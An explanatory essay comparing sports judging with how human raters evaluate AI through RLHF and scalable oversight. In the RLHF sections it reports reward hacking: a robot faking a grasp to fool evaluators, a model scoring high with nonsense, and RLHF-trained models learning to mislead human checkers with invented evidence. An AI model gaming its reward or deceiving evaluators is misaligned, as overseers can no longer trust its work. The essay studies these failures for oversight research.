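# What judged sports can teach about evaluating AI behavior that the evaluator cannot perform

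## Why compare sports judging with human feedback on AI?

In judged sports such as gymnastics, figure skating and diving, the result depends on marks that officials give for how an athlete performed, and not only on time, distance or goals. These officials routinely score movements that they never could do or no longer can, and the sports' federations have spent more than a century dealing with the consequences. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now similarly pay people to score or compare the outputs of AI models, and use those judgments to shape how the models behave. Increasingly, these people rate work that they could not have produced themselves.

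### Athletes, judges and governing bodies

*Practical Skills of Rhythmic Gymnastics Judges* points out that a rhythmic gymnast's score comes solely from judges. They assess countable things, such as the number and difficulty of the elements, as well as matters of taste, such as the harmony of music and movement. In ski jumping, by contrast, the judges' marks are only part of the result. In *Judging the Judges*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) compared the marking in eight sports, including diving, dressage and ski jumping, and found that it works in much the same way in all of them. Each judge watches the performance, follows written guidelines and gives a mark between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum, which stands for perfection. The mark reflects how well the athlete executed the performance, less penalties for mistakes. Panels range from three judges at some snowboard and aerial skiing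 events to nine in figure skating. Most of the judges are unpaid volunteers with other jobs.

The written guidelines are a rubric, a list of what counts in a performance and how many points each item adds or removes. In gymnastics the rubric is called the Code of Points, and the governing body revises it every four years.

The rules of the International Skating Union (ISU), figure skating's governing body, divide scoring unusually clearly between two groups of officials. The technical panel, made up of a controller and two specialists from different countries, decides which jumps, spins and steps the skater performed and at what level of difficulty. Its members can consult slow-motion replay, and they settle disagreements by majority. Each element has a base value, the points that the ISU sets in advance for attempting it. The judges, nine at most, grade only quality. They give every element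 a grade of execution from -5 to +5 and mark the whole program for composition, presentation and skating skills. Their marks count toward the skater's total as a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the highest and the lowest.

In *Judging panels and implications*, MacMadame copied to a skating forum the list of officials for the men's part of the team event at the 2026 Winter Olympics. It has nine judges from nine countries, a Czech referee, a Finnish technical controller, and specialists from Australia and Canada. The judges did not have to settle whether a jump had three rotations or four. People who rate AI outputs often have to work out both what the model did and how well it did it.

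A sport's governing body oversees the officials, writes the rubric and decides who may apply it. The international gymnastics federation sorts its judges into four categories, and only those in Category 1 may work at major international competitions, according to Heiniger and Mercier's companion paper on gymnastics, also titled *Judging the Judges* (2018). Skating's governing body, the ISU, appointed its first head of officials for figure skating in July (ISU, 2026).

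### How raters' judgments train a model

The AI practice most like sports judging is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. This works well when a programmer can specify what to reward, as in a game with a score. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a fair summary, so RLHF derives the reward from people's judgments.

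*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure for language models. Developers start with a model already trained on a great deal of text and train it further on good answers written by people. These are expensive to collect, and for qualities like tone or creativity there is no single correct answer. It is often much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, so developers have the model produce several answers to the same question and ask raters to choose. In one published dataset, the question was who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the rater preferred that answer.

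From many thousands of such choices the developers train a reward model, a separate model that predicts the score a rater would give. The usual assumption is that every answer has a hidden quality *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal quality scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scored answer's chance to about 73 percent, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every answer would not change the predictions, and no score is equivalent to a gymnast's perfect mark.

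In the last step, the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a language model trained hard enough to raise its score will exploit the reward model's errors. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the extreme result, in which a model produces nonsense that still earns a high reward. To limit this, the developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from its earlier behavior.

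The closest equivalent in sport to a reward model is a coach who has seen enough judged routines to tell a gymnast what score a panel would give, and who runs every training session. If the coach has misread the judges, or if the judges reward the wrong thing, the gymnast will practice the error daily.

### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

Modern RLHF has an early link to gymnastics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a way to teach tasks that people can recognize but not necessarily demonstrate. For example, they taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. Programmers commonly teach robots by demonstration, but even a person who can do a backflip cannot easily demonstrate one for a body so unlike a human's.

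The agent, the program that controlled the robot, began by moving at random. At intervals the software showed a person two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and the person picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The person could also declare a tie, or say that the clips were impossible to compare, in which case the software discarded the pair. (A competition judge has no such option and must enter a mark.) The software fitted a reward model to the choices so far, trained the agent against that model, and drew new pairs from the improved behavior, favoring those for which several versions of the reward model made different predictions. To allow for human error, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random.

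OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. By then it had practiced for about 70 hours in simulation. For comparison, the team spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which multiplied backward rotation by terms for height and other quantities. The formula also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one in the team's view. The formula was like a sports rubric and the comparisons were like a judge's eye, and on this one movement the comparisons worked better. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers made the comparisons themselves, knowing exactly what they wanted, and also decided which backflip was more elegant.

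Their other experiments are better evidence on how such feedback works, because many of them used tasks with a true score to check against and contractors who had only a sentence or two of instructions. On simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the judgments did not cover behavior that appeared later, and an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to keep up endless rallies, avoiding losing points without trying to win any.

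Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent absolute scores. Skating judges have the harder task because, under the ISU's system, they are supposed to mark each skater without reference to the others.

In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI dealt with that case by adding lines to the picture to make depth easier to see, but conceded that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what correct behavior looks like. A backflip suits the method well because almost everyone knows what a correct one looks like. *Preference Transformer* (2023) later reported that a robot had learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons, using a reward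 model that could take into account what had happened earlier in the jump, such as how many rotations the robot had already made.

By then researchers had long since moved the procedure from robots to text, where raters' habits still shaped what the models learned. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that raters of summaries favored sentences copied from the source, and the model learned to copy. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a later project in which raters preferred long summaries, and the model learned to write up to the maximum length.

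### Why the difficulty is now practical

AI developers still use human raters. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses them. Many developers also use an AI judge, a language model that scores in place of a person or alongside one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as brittle.

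Some of the AI work that people review is now better than what trained professionals produce. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reported a test by Mercor, a company that supplies expert data to AI developers. Twelve licensed junior accountants attempted four well-defined tasks and averaged about 37 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise training methods that would reduce faults such as deception in a model. The best methods from AI agents did better. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews of academic articles better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could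 construct.

Other results are less favorable to the models. On 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe, *EuroExec* (2026) counted over 90 percent of the human experts' answers as solutions, but only about half of the best models'. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts a study in which an AI agent spent six days on open research problems and wrote two papers, both of which expert reviewers rejected. The models' lead is clearest on bounded tasks with a definite standard of success, which are also the easiest to check.

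A rater who lacks the skill to judge a model's work can err in either direction. He may approve something that only looks right, as the evaluators of the gripping robot did. He may also mark down a correct answer because he cannot follow it, a possibility that *Deep Learning for Physicists* raises. Training would then steer the model away from its best work. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* compares such a rater to a student who has to mark the teacher's solution.

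Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. The term has two meanings, both given in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In a 2016 paper, Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used it for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Sports judging bears mainly on the second meaning, because a skating panel can pay attention throughout a four-minute program and any doubt is about its competence. In this sense, scalable oversight includes any method for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot do or cannot fully check. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

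There is a serious objection to looking to sport for help. Federations improve judging mostly by selecting judges, training them and giving them better tools. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers very similar measures for AI and expects them to fall short on research tasks that are hard to supervise, because human judgment has limits that training cannot remove. Christiano, who led the backflip paper, holds a related view. In an interview published in November (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gave no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligent system. If these views are right, lessons from sport may still improve how people rate AI today, but they would not solve the long-term problem.

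### Three meanings of "cannot perform"

How much the sports can teach also depends on why the evaluator cannot do the task. In the mildest case, the evaluator once did a weaker version of it. U.S. Figure Skating's *Officiate* page requires technical specialists to have competed, or coached a skater, at novice level or higher, which is well below the level of the jumps they may later have to identify. Both the judges and the skaters in *Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists’ Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* had experience of the double Axel, the jump they were grading. The people who compared the peer reviews also had experience of the work, even if they could not have done it as well. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reported that they were former journal editors, who mostly preferred the AI's reviews without knowing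 which ones it had written.

Sometimes the evaluator has never been able to do the task, but other people can. Some gymnastics judges are in this position. *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* discusses a study of regional judges, only some of whom could perform the balance beam skill they were marking. For AI, Bowman and colleagues give the example of people without medical training trying to get reliable medical advice from a language model. They propose experiments in which such non-experts supervise the model without specialist help, and specialists then check how well they did. That check is possible only because somebody knows the answer. The backflip example roughly fits here, though its raters had the advantage of having seen the movement done.

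The hardest case is work that nobody has done before. The evaluator has no experience of the task and no specialist to consult, and can only test the result indirectly. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing problems where they could use a benchmark, rather than a person's opinion, to determine whether a method worked. Many valuable tasks have no such benchmark. In judged sports, a new move is usually a familiar one with an extra twist or rotation, so the judges already know similar moves.

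Whether a rater could have produced an output depends on the rater. A licensed accountant could attempt a tax calculation that is beyond a general rater who has never kept books. Most of the evidence from judged sports concerns officials who come from inside the sport and once performed an easier version of what they now judge. It therefore applies most directly to AI work that a practitioner reviews, less directly to work that someone outside the field rates, and only by a long extrapolation to work without precedent.

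## Can people judge well what they cannot do themselves?

People usually justify trusting a judge who cannot do a backflip by saying that judging is easier than doing. This is clearly true in some fields. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. AI developers have relied on the same idea. OpenAI's 2022 plan for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, was based on the assumption that evaluating such research would be substantially easier than producing it.

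Multiplication is a reliable way to check factors because it follows a fixed procedure and takes no talent for finding them. Software can sometimes be checked in a similar way. In one of Huyen's examples, a program meant to find the greatest common divisor of 15 and 20 is wrong if it returns anything but 5. Without such a procedure, the evaluator has to understand the work, and checking it may no longer be easier than doing it. Huyen points out that most people can tell when a first grader's arithmetic is wrong, but few can do the same for doctoral-level mathematics. Similarly, a garbled summary of a book is easy to reject, but checking a coherent one may require reading the book.

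Gymnastics judging falls between these cases. No formula determines the execution score, and the judge usually sees the movement only once. Yet spectators can't do a vault in large part because they lack the strength, flexibility and nerve, none of which they need to notice bent knees. Researchers have therefore asked whether doing a movement also teaches people to see it better.

### Does it help to have done the move?

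Alexandra Pizzera tested this in 2012. She asked 58 gymnastics judges to mark videos of 31 gymnasts performing the same skill on the balance beam, which only some of the judges could do themselves. She set a reference score for each video using detailed video analysis and ratings from expert judges who had replays and slow motion. The judges who could do the skill came closer to the reference scores. According to *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* (Pizzera, 2015), this ability explained 26 percent of the variation in the judges' results. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5, a large effect for psychology, though almost three quarters of the variation remained unexplained. Adding general experience as a gymnast, spectator or judge did not improve the prediction of the judges' results.

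Pizzera's explanation is that the brain stores seeing a movement and doing it in a shared form, so practicing one improves the other. Some laboratory evidence supports her. Casile and Giese taught blindfolded people an odd way of coordinating their arms and legs, and afterward these people were better at recognizing the pattern by sight. *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* sets out a simpler possibility, that practice teaches people which visible details matter. If so, a federation could teach the same details to judges who have never done the move.

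The benefit did not appear on the vault. In *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*, Pizzera, Möller and Plessner (2018) showed judges clips of a handspring vault with half turns. Judges with higher licenses marked more accurately than those with lower ones, but judges who could do the vault did no better than those who could not. Both experiments compared groups that already existed, so the judges who could do the beam skill may have differed from the others in age, commitment or recent training. The benefit could also be real but limited to certain skills.

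*Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, by Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas, offers the comparison closest to the question in the heading. It compared 23 licensed judges who had never been able to do a handspring on the vault with 23 sport science students who could all do it but had never judged or studied the judging guidelines. The judges had an average of eight years' judging experience. Everyone saw three sample vaults with typical marks, then marked 20 more from 0 to 8.

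The students were stricter by about one point on average, but the two groups ranked the vaults in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Medals depend on this order, and reward models also learn from order when raters choose between two answers. This evidence suggests that a judge who has never performed a skill can rank performances of it about as an athlete would.

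Heinen and colleagues had no reference scores, so the two groups could have agreed and both been wrong. They also didn't test anyone who lacked both kinds of experience, and a complete beginner might have produced a similar ranking after seeing the three samples.

Their further analysis suggests that the groups used different criteria to reach similar rankings. Nine physical measurements, including takeoff speed and the angle at which the body met the vault, predicted the judges' marks well, though this fit may be partly due to chance because nine measurements are a lot for 20 vaults. The students' marks followed the overall resemblance to a model vault more closely. In *The relationship between the perceived movement quality and the kinematic pattern*, Mack, Schmidt and Heinen (2021) later found no correlation between the quality observers perceived and the overall pattern of movement.

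In figure skating, researchers have compared judges with equally able skaters. In *Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists’ Gaze Location and Kinematics Data*, both groups' grades for the double Axel were about one point away from the official ones. A recent manuscript, *Exploring the influence of judging experience on individual differences in figure skating*, reanalyzes these errors. The skaters were off by 0.91 on average and the judges by 1.06, a difference that could easily be chance with three people in each group. The judges agreed with each other more than the skaters did on most of the criteria, such as whether a jump looked effortless, but not on the final grade. The judges held junior licenses, so at most, the data suggest that a little training makes people more consistent about details before it improves the grades they give.

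Outside these sports, the value of having been an athlete varies. Pizzera and Raab studied 370 officials from soccer, handball, ice hockey and trampoline. Years of officiating best predicted how well trampoline judges performed, and years as an athlete helped too. Among soccer referees, years of watching the game mattered more. The performance measures came partly from written exams and observers' evaluation forms, which are weaker standards than slow-motion replay.

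Pizzera and Raab also tested whether people judge better after being given the experience. For six weeks they trained soccer players to fake being fouled, while a second group watched and a third did neither. The players who had practiced faking were no better at judging fouls immediately afterward, but did better on a later test. Pizzera describes this delayed gain in a review, but in its conclusion she cites the experiment as a case in which physical training did not help. The experiment is weak evidence for giving judges physical training.

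### What experienced judges do differently

If doing the move helps judges only sometimes, their skill must come largely from other sources, including anticipation. Diane Ste-Marie compared expert and novice gymnastics judges and found that the experts were better at anticipating the next element and knew the rules in more depth. Experts can write down the symbol for each skill while watching, without consulting the Code of Points. Novices at real competitions were worse at doing both at once, and a judge who looks down to work out a symbol may miss the next fault.

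Judges can keep their eyes on the athlete and still fail to report errors, though. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* (Ziv, Lidor and colleagues, 2020) reviews 12 studies that tracked officials' eyes. In one, on rhythmic gymnastics, novices looked away from the video less than national and international judges did, but the international judges performed best. Every group reported fewer than 40 percent of the errors. The experienced judges looked at the errors they didn't report for as long as they looked at the ones they did. They either didn't register the unreported errors or didn't think them worth reporting.

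Where judges look seems to change with experience. In a 1980 study of beam routines, four national judges looked more at the upper body and three local judges more at the legs. The national judges shifted their gaze less often and made half as many mistakes, but seven people are too few to rule out chance. In the 2018 vault experiment, the higher-licensed judges also looked more at the head and arms, but their eyes stopped in more places than those of lower-licensed judges. Ziv and colleagues advise caution about training officials to copy experts' eye movements, because the evidence is scarce and sometimes contradictory. In one soccer study they reviewed, international assistant referees made the right offside call 83.5 percent of the time and national ones 74.5 percent, although both groups mostly looked at the same place.

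Playing experience does not give people this skill either. In a rugby study, experienced players who had never refereed judged videos of scrums less accurately than both elite referees and trainees from a university refereeing academy. *Decision-making skills and deliberate practice in elite association football referees* also found that referees made better decisions from video than players did. In pole vaulting, however, athletes were about as accurate as judges at spotting illegal contact with the bar, and spectators were less accurate than both.

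### When the seat decides what the judge sees

Some errors depend on where the judge sits. On the still rings, a gymnast holding a cross should have both arms horizontal, and judges deduct more points the further the arms are from horizontal. In *Judging the cross on rings* (2005), Plessner and Schallies showed 40 judges and 40 laypeople photographs of gymnasts holding a cross, taken at the same moment from different viewpoints, and asked them to estimate the angle of the arms in degrees. Half of the participants also had to judge how long each picture had stayed on the screen, to test whether distraction made their estimates worse.

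The judges did much better overall than the laypeople, but the viewing angle produced systematic errors. Simple geometry shows why the task is hard. Seen from the side, the arms look shorter while any drop in height looks the same, so the slope appears steeper. For a distant viewer at the height of the rings,

tan(apparent slope) = tan(true slope) / cos(viewing angle),

where the viewing angle is zero directly in front of the gymnast. Arms that slope by 10 degrees appear to slope by about 14 degrees from a seat 45 degrees to the side, and by about 19 degrees from a seat 60 degrees to the side. A judge has to correct for this mentally, within seconds. One who corrects too little will deduct for a larger fault than the gymnast committed.

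In a similar task, sixteen Greek judges evaluated the inverted cross, which the gymnast holds upside down, from photographs taken at three angles. *Influence of angle of view on judges' evaluations of inverted cross* reports that their judgments were most precise at 45 degrees. The best viewing angle may therefore differ from skill to skill.

A judge who had once done a cross would not have a better view of one. The same kind of weakness affected the evaluators of the robot that held its gripper between the camera and the object, even though they could all have picked up the object themselves. In both cases, changing what the evaluator sees would help more than choosing an evaluator who is better at the task.

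### People who never could perform

Nearly all international gymnastics judges are former gymnasts, so even excellent marking by the officials whom Heiniger and Mercier evaluated would be weak evidence of how well people judge what they could never do. Some federations require judges to have competed. In Germany, for example, prospective dressage judges must have won medals as riders at a certain level. Even the judges in Heinen and colleagues' experiment who could not do the handspring vault had some basic gymnastics experience.

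The study that comes closest to testing complete outsiders is from soccer. In 2012 Renden and colleagues asked referees, skilled players, fans who used wheelchairs and novices to decide whether falling players had been fouled or had dived. A panel of experts set the correct answers using replays from several angles. The referees and players were the most accurate. The fans had watched a lot of soccer but were no better than the novices.

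This rules out the idea that long exposure is enough, but it does not show that judges must have played the sport, because the fans had no training as referees. An experiment could test this by training people who had never done gymnastics as judges for several years, then comparing their marks with those of equally trained former gymnasts. Until someone runs it, the sports evidence supports only the narrower claim that trained judges who have done a sport can mark particular skills they could never do.

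The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have studied a similar question in science. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, fluency in its language without the ability to practice it. People acquire this fluency by talking with practitioners for years. A science journalist, the manager of a large research project, or a coach who never competed may have it.

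Collins tested the idea on himself after decades of studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. He and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins. In similar tests by Collins and his colleagues, color-blind people, who have heard others talk about color all their lives, were hard to tell from people with normal color vision. People without perfect pitch, who have rarely heard it discussed, could be identified when they pretended to have it.

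Interactional expertise helps explain how someone who has never competed might become a competent judge. However, the tests measured only whether a person could talk like an expert. Collins did not have to decide whether a new detector design would work, and a judge needs to get that kind of question right. The tests also show that even experts cannot always tell fluency from the ability to do the work. This matters for anyone who rates AI, because language models are extremely fluent.

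### Raters facing work beyond them

A gymnastics judge who cannot vault mostly lacks physical ability, which judging does not require. But a rater who cannot solve a physics problem usually lacks knowledge they would also need to recognize a wrong solution. So the finding that judges can rank vaults they cannot do is weak evidence that laypeople can rate expert work.

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) directly measures how well people recognize correct answers to very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question is multiple choice, with four options, so people do not have to produce the answer themselves. Those with or working toward a doctorate in the relevant subject chose correctly about 65 percent of the time. Highly educated people from other fields could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question, but they scored only 34 percent,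 compared with 25 percent for guessing. The gap is large by design, because the question writers were trying to write questions that outsiders would get wrong. Still, the result shows that general intelligence, time and a search engine do not always make it easy to recognize a correct answer.

Those wrong answers did not come from a system trained to win the reader's approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied systems that are trained this way. They used a standard form of RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct, and the researchers compared their decisions with known answers.

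After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. On the reading questions, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators thought to run. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive, but training had rewarded approval, which they could sometimes gain without being right.

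The evaluators who checked the programs could program, so inability does not fully explain why they missed errors. They were short of time, and the remaining errors were the kind that people in a hurry tend to miss. Similarly, the gymnastics judges looked at faults that they did not report. The models were weak by current standards, so the exact figures are out of date, but the mechanism does not depend on a weak model, and a stronger one has more ways to be convincing. The evaluators also had no help from AI critics or debates between models, which developers have proposed for this problem.

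Later work shows that even practitioners can misjudge a plausible idea before someone tries it. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated research ideas from an AI system as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas without substantially changing them. Each researcher spent over 100 hours and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing which ideas came from the AI. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. All the reviewers worked in the field and could have done such projects themselves, but those who rated the ideas had only descriptions to judge.

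The same doubt applies to the former journal editors who preferred AI-written peer reviews. A review can be thorough, clear and well organized but still be wrong about the paper's central flaw.

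## How does a rubric turn a performance into a number?

A rubric replaces one large question, how good a routine was, with many small ones, such as how far the gymnast bent his knees. A formula then combines the answers into a score. Gymnastics, diving and figure skating use different formulas but follow the same basic steps. Before the competition, the federation assigns each movement a value based on its difficulty. At the event, one person or group establishes which movements the athlete did, and a separate panel grades how well the athlete did them. The graders never have to decide whether a shaky triple somersault deserves more than a clean double, because the formula determines that from their grades and the assigned values.

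### Gymnastics: add the difficulty, subtract the faults

Judges give a gymnast two scores. They add points to a difficulty score that starts at zero and deduct points from an execution score that starts at 10. The international federation's rules for aerobic gymnastics call these methods positive and negative judging (World Gymnastics, *Scoring*, 2025).

FIG's men's Code of Points for 2025 to 2028, *Men's Artistic Gymnastics*, gives every element a letter from A, worth 0.1 points, to J, worth 1.0. Two difficulty judges record the whole routine in symbols and may confer about it. They count eight elements: the dismount and the best seven others, with at most four from any one group of similar movements.

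One example routine in the Code has ten elements. The eight that count are four Bs, two Cs, an E and a D dismount, which are worth 2.3 points together. The gymnast also earns up to half a point for each of three groups of movements he includes, and the value of his dismount counts a second time. Together these add 1.7 points, which brings the difficulty score to 4.0 before any bonus for linking hard elements or landing without a step.

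Meanwhile, seven execution judges work alone and enter their deductions within 20 seconds of the finish. A small error costs 0.1, a medium one 0.3, a large one 0.5 and a fall 1.0. The average of the middle three totals comes off the 10 points:

Final score = difficulty + (10 − average deduction) − other penalties

If the deductions in the example average 1.5, the gymnast scores 4.0 + 8.5 = 12.5. The Code requires execution judges to ignore difficulty and deduct the same amount for the same fault on an easy element as on a hard one.

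A large execution error can also lower a gymnast's difficulty score. When a gymnast holds a strength position on the rings, an error of more than 5 and up to 20 degrees is small, and one of up to 45 degrees is medium. Beyond 45 degrees, the execution judges deduct for a large error and the difficulty judges don't count the element. An E element, which is worth 0.5 points, therefore loses 0.3 points if it is held 44 degrees out of position. At 46 degrees, it loses 0.5 for execution and, unless another element can take its place, its full difficulty value, so the extra two degrees lower the total score by 0.7 points.

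Judges can also misread an angle even when the rubric sets exact limits. Arms that slope by 15 degrees in a cross are a small error, but to a judge seated 45 degrees to the side they appear to slope by almost 21 degrees, which is a medium error with three times the deduction.

### Diving: multiply

According to World Aquatics' *Diving Competition Regulations* (2024), divers normally describe their dives in advance by submitting a list of codes at least 24 hours before the first round. In the code 107C, the 1 means a forward dive, the 0 means no "flying" phase, the 7 means seven half somersaults, and the C means a tucked body. The judges see the code on a board before the diver takes off. A diver who does a different dive from the one listed scores zero for it.

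A dive's difficulty comes from a five-part formula covering the somersaults, body position, twists, approach and entry. In World Aquatics' *Degree of difficulty* (2024), three and a half somersaults from the three-meter board are worth 2.8. A tuck adds nothing for a forward dive, so the forward three and a half somersaults in tuck (107C) has a difficulty of 2.8. The same dive in the harder pike position, with straight legs, has a difficulty of 3.1.

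At major events seven judges each give a mark from 0 to 10, in half points, without consulting one another. The middle three count:

Score = difficulty × (sum of the middle three marks)

Three 8s give the tucked dive 2.8 × 24 = 67.2 points and the piked dive 3.1 × 24 = 74.4. The harder position adds 7.2 points here, but would add only 3.6 with three 4s. Because diving multiplies difficulty by execution, a harder dive adds more points for athletes who perform it well, and each lost mark also takes away more points. In gymnastics, replacing an element with one worth 0.3 more adds 0.3 points whether the rest of the routine is beautiful or sloppy.

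A federation can also assign every performance the same difficulty. In the first two rounds of synchronized diving, that value is 2.0 whatever the formula would give, so a harder dive brings no advantage.

### Figure skating: one set of Olympic twizzles

In skating, the judges' grades of execution, once converted into points, raise or lower the base value of each element.

Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France opened their free dance at the 2026 Winter Olympics with synchronized twizzles, rapid turns on one foot that partners do side by side as they travel across the ice. The technical panel put her turns at level 4, the highest, and his at level 3. According to the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), that gave the element a base value of 6.47. The nine judges then graded it 3, 2, 3, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Without the 0 and one of the 4s, the average is 19/7, or about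 2.71. Each grade was worth about 0.73 points for this element, so the conversion gave 1.97:

6.47 + 1.97 = 8.44

Their closest rivals, Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States, scored 9.54 for their twizzles, 1.10 points more than the French couple. The level of Cizeron's turns accounted for 0.37 of the gap, because two level 4s have a base value of 6.84, and lower grades from the judges accounted for the other 0.73. A coach could act on that breakdown. Despite the detailed criteria, one judge thought the twizzles merely acceptable while two others found them very good, and the sheet doesn't show why.

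The ISU also decides how much of an element's value should depend on quality. The French couple's choreographic step sequence had a base value of 1.10, and all nine judges gave it the maximum grade of 5, which added 4.15. Quality accounted for almost four fifths of the points for those steps, but less than a quarter for the twizzles.

Over the whole program, the top three couples had identical base values:

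| Couple | Base values | Converted grades | Components | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fournier Beaudry and Cizeron (France) | 46.79 | 30.27 | 58.58 | 135.64 |
| Chock and Bates (United States) | 46.79 | 29.96 | 57.92 | 134.67 |
| Gilles and Poirier (Canada) | 46.79 | 28.21 | 56.56 | 131.56 |

Judgments of quality therefore determined their order in the free dance. The French couple led by 0.97 points, about two thirds of which came from the components.

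The components cover what the grades for individual elements leave out, such as whether the program holds together and what the couple does between elements. Composition is how the skaters design the program in relation to the music, presentation is how expressively and musically they perform it, and skating skills are their technique and movement throughout. Judges mark each component out of 10, and in the free dance the average counts double. Components supplied 43 percent of the winners' points.

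They are also the least itemized part of the score, and judges may not separate them well. Among the first 19 couples, the component averages ranged from 7.14 to 9.82, but no couple's own three averages differed by more than 0.40. Couples who are good at one component may be good at all of them, or judges may form a single impression and enter it three times. The ISU cut the components from five to three after the 2021–22 season because it had found the criteria too numerous and often unclear.

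### When marks were only a ranking

Skating's older 6.0 system gave each judge much more to do. According to *Judging by the Rules?* (Lom, 2024), every judge both identified the elements and evaluated them, then gave one mark for technique and one for presentation, each out of 6.0. Judges had to make set deductions for certain mistakes in the short program, but they had no comparable list for the long program and relied mostly on their overall impression.

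Each judge's marks were used only to rank the skaters, and the judges' rankings determined the places. A judge who gave one skater a total of 11.7 and another 11.6 had the same effect on the result as a judge who put the first skater two points ahead.

To combine the two programs, officials multiplied a skater's place in the short program by 0.5, added the place in the long program, and gave the title to the skater with the lowest total. Under this system, two skaters could swap places after both had finished. Suppose Anna wins the short program and Beth comes fourth. With one skater left in the long program, Beth is first and Anna second. Anna leads overall, with 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 against Beth's 2 + 1 = 3. The last skater, who came tenth in the short program and is too far behind to win, then places between them. Anna drops to third in the long program and her total rises to 3.5, so Beth takes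 the title.

Under the current system, a third skater's points cannot reverse the order of two others. Judges can no longer say only that one performance was better than another, as raters do in RLHF. A reward model can use many such choices to recover the size of the differences, whereas the 6.0 system permanently discarded it.

### A machine that reads the skating rubric

Separating difficulty from quality helps automatic scoring too. In *Rubric-Constrained Figure Skating Scoring*, Rai and Kovashka built a model that scores videos of skaters' short programs. Most earlier systems predicted one technical score for the whole video. Differences in difficulty dominate that score, since a triple Axel has a base value of 8.0 and a double has 3.3. Difficulty is also easier to recognize than quality, so a system could predict scores quite well while learning little about quality.

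Rai and Kovashka gave their model the list of elements and had it look up their base values, so it had to predict only the grades. It predicted them by measuring how closely its representation of each element matched sentences from the judges' rubric, such as a description of a fall. On a standard set of videos, the mean squared error fell from 19.05 for the best earlier system to 9.34, and the correlation between the predicted and official rankings rose from 0.70 to 0.84. Only some of this improvement came from the rubric, because looking up the base values also helped.

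The researchers also checked 56 elements by hand to see which parts of the video the model was using. Its attention fell on an element 35.7 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent without their improvements. In most cases, its attention was still on the skating between elements. A score that comes with reasons from a rubric may be accurate even though those reasons did not produce it.

### Rubrics for AI answers

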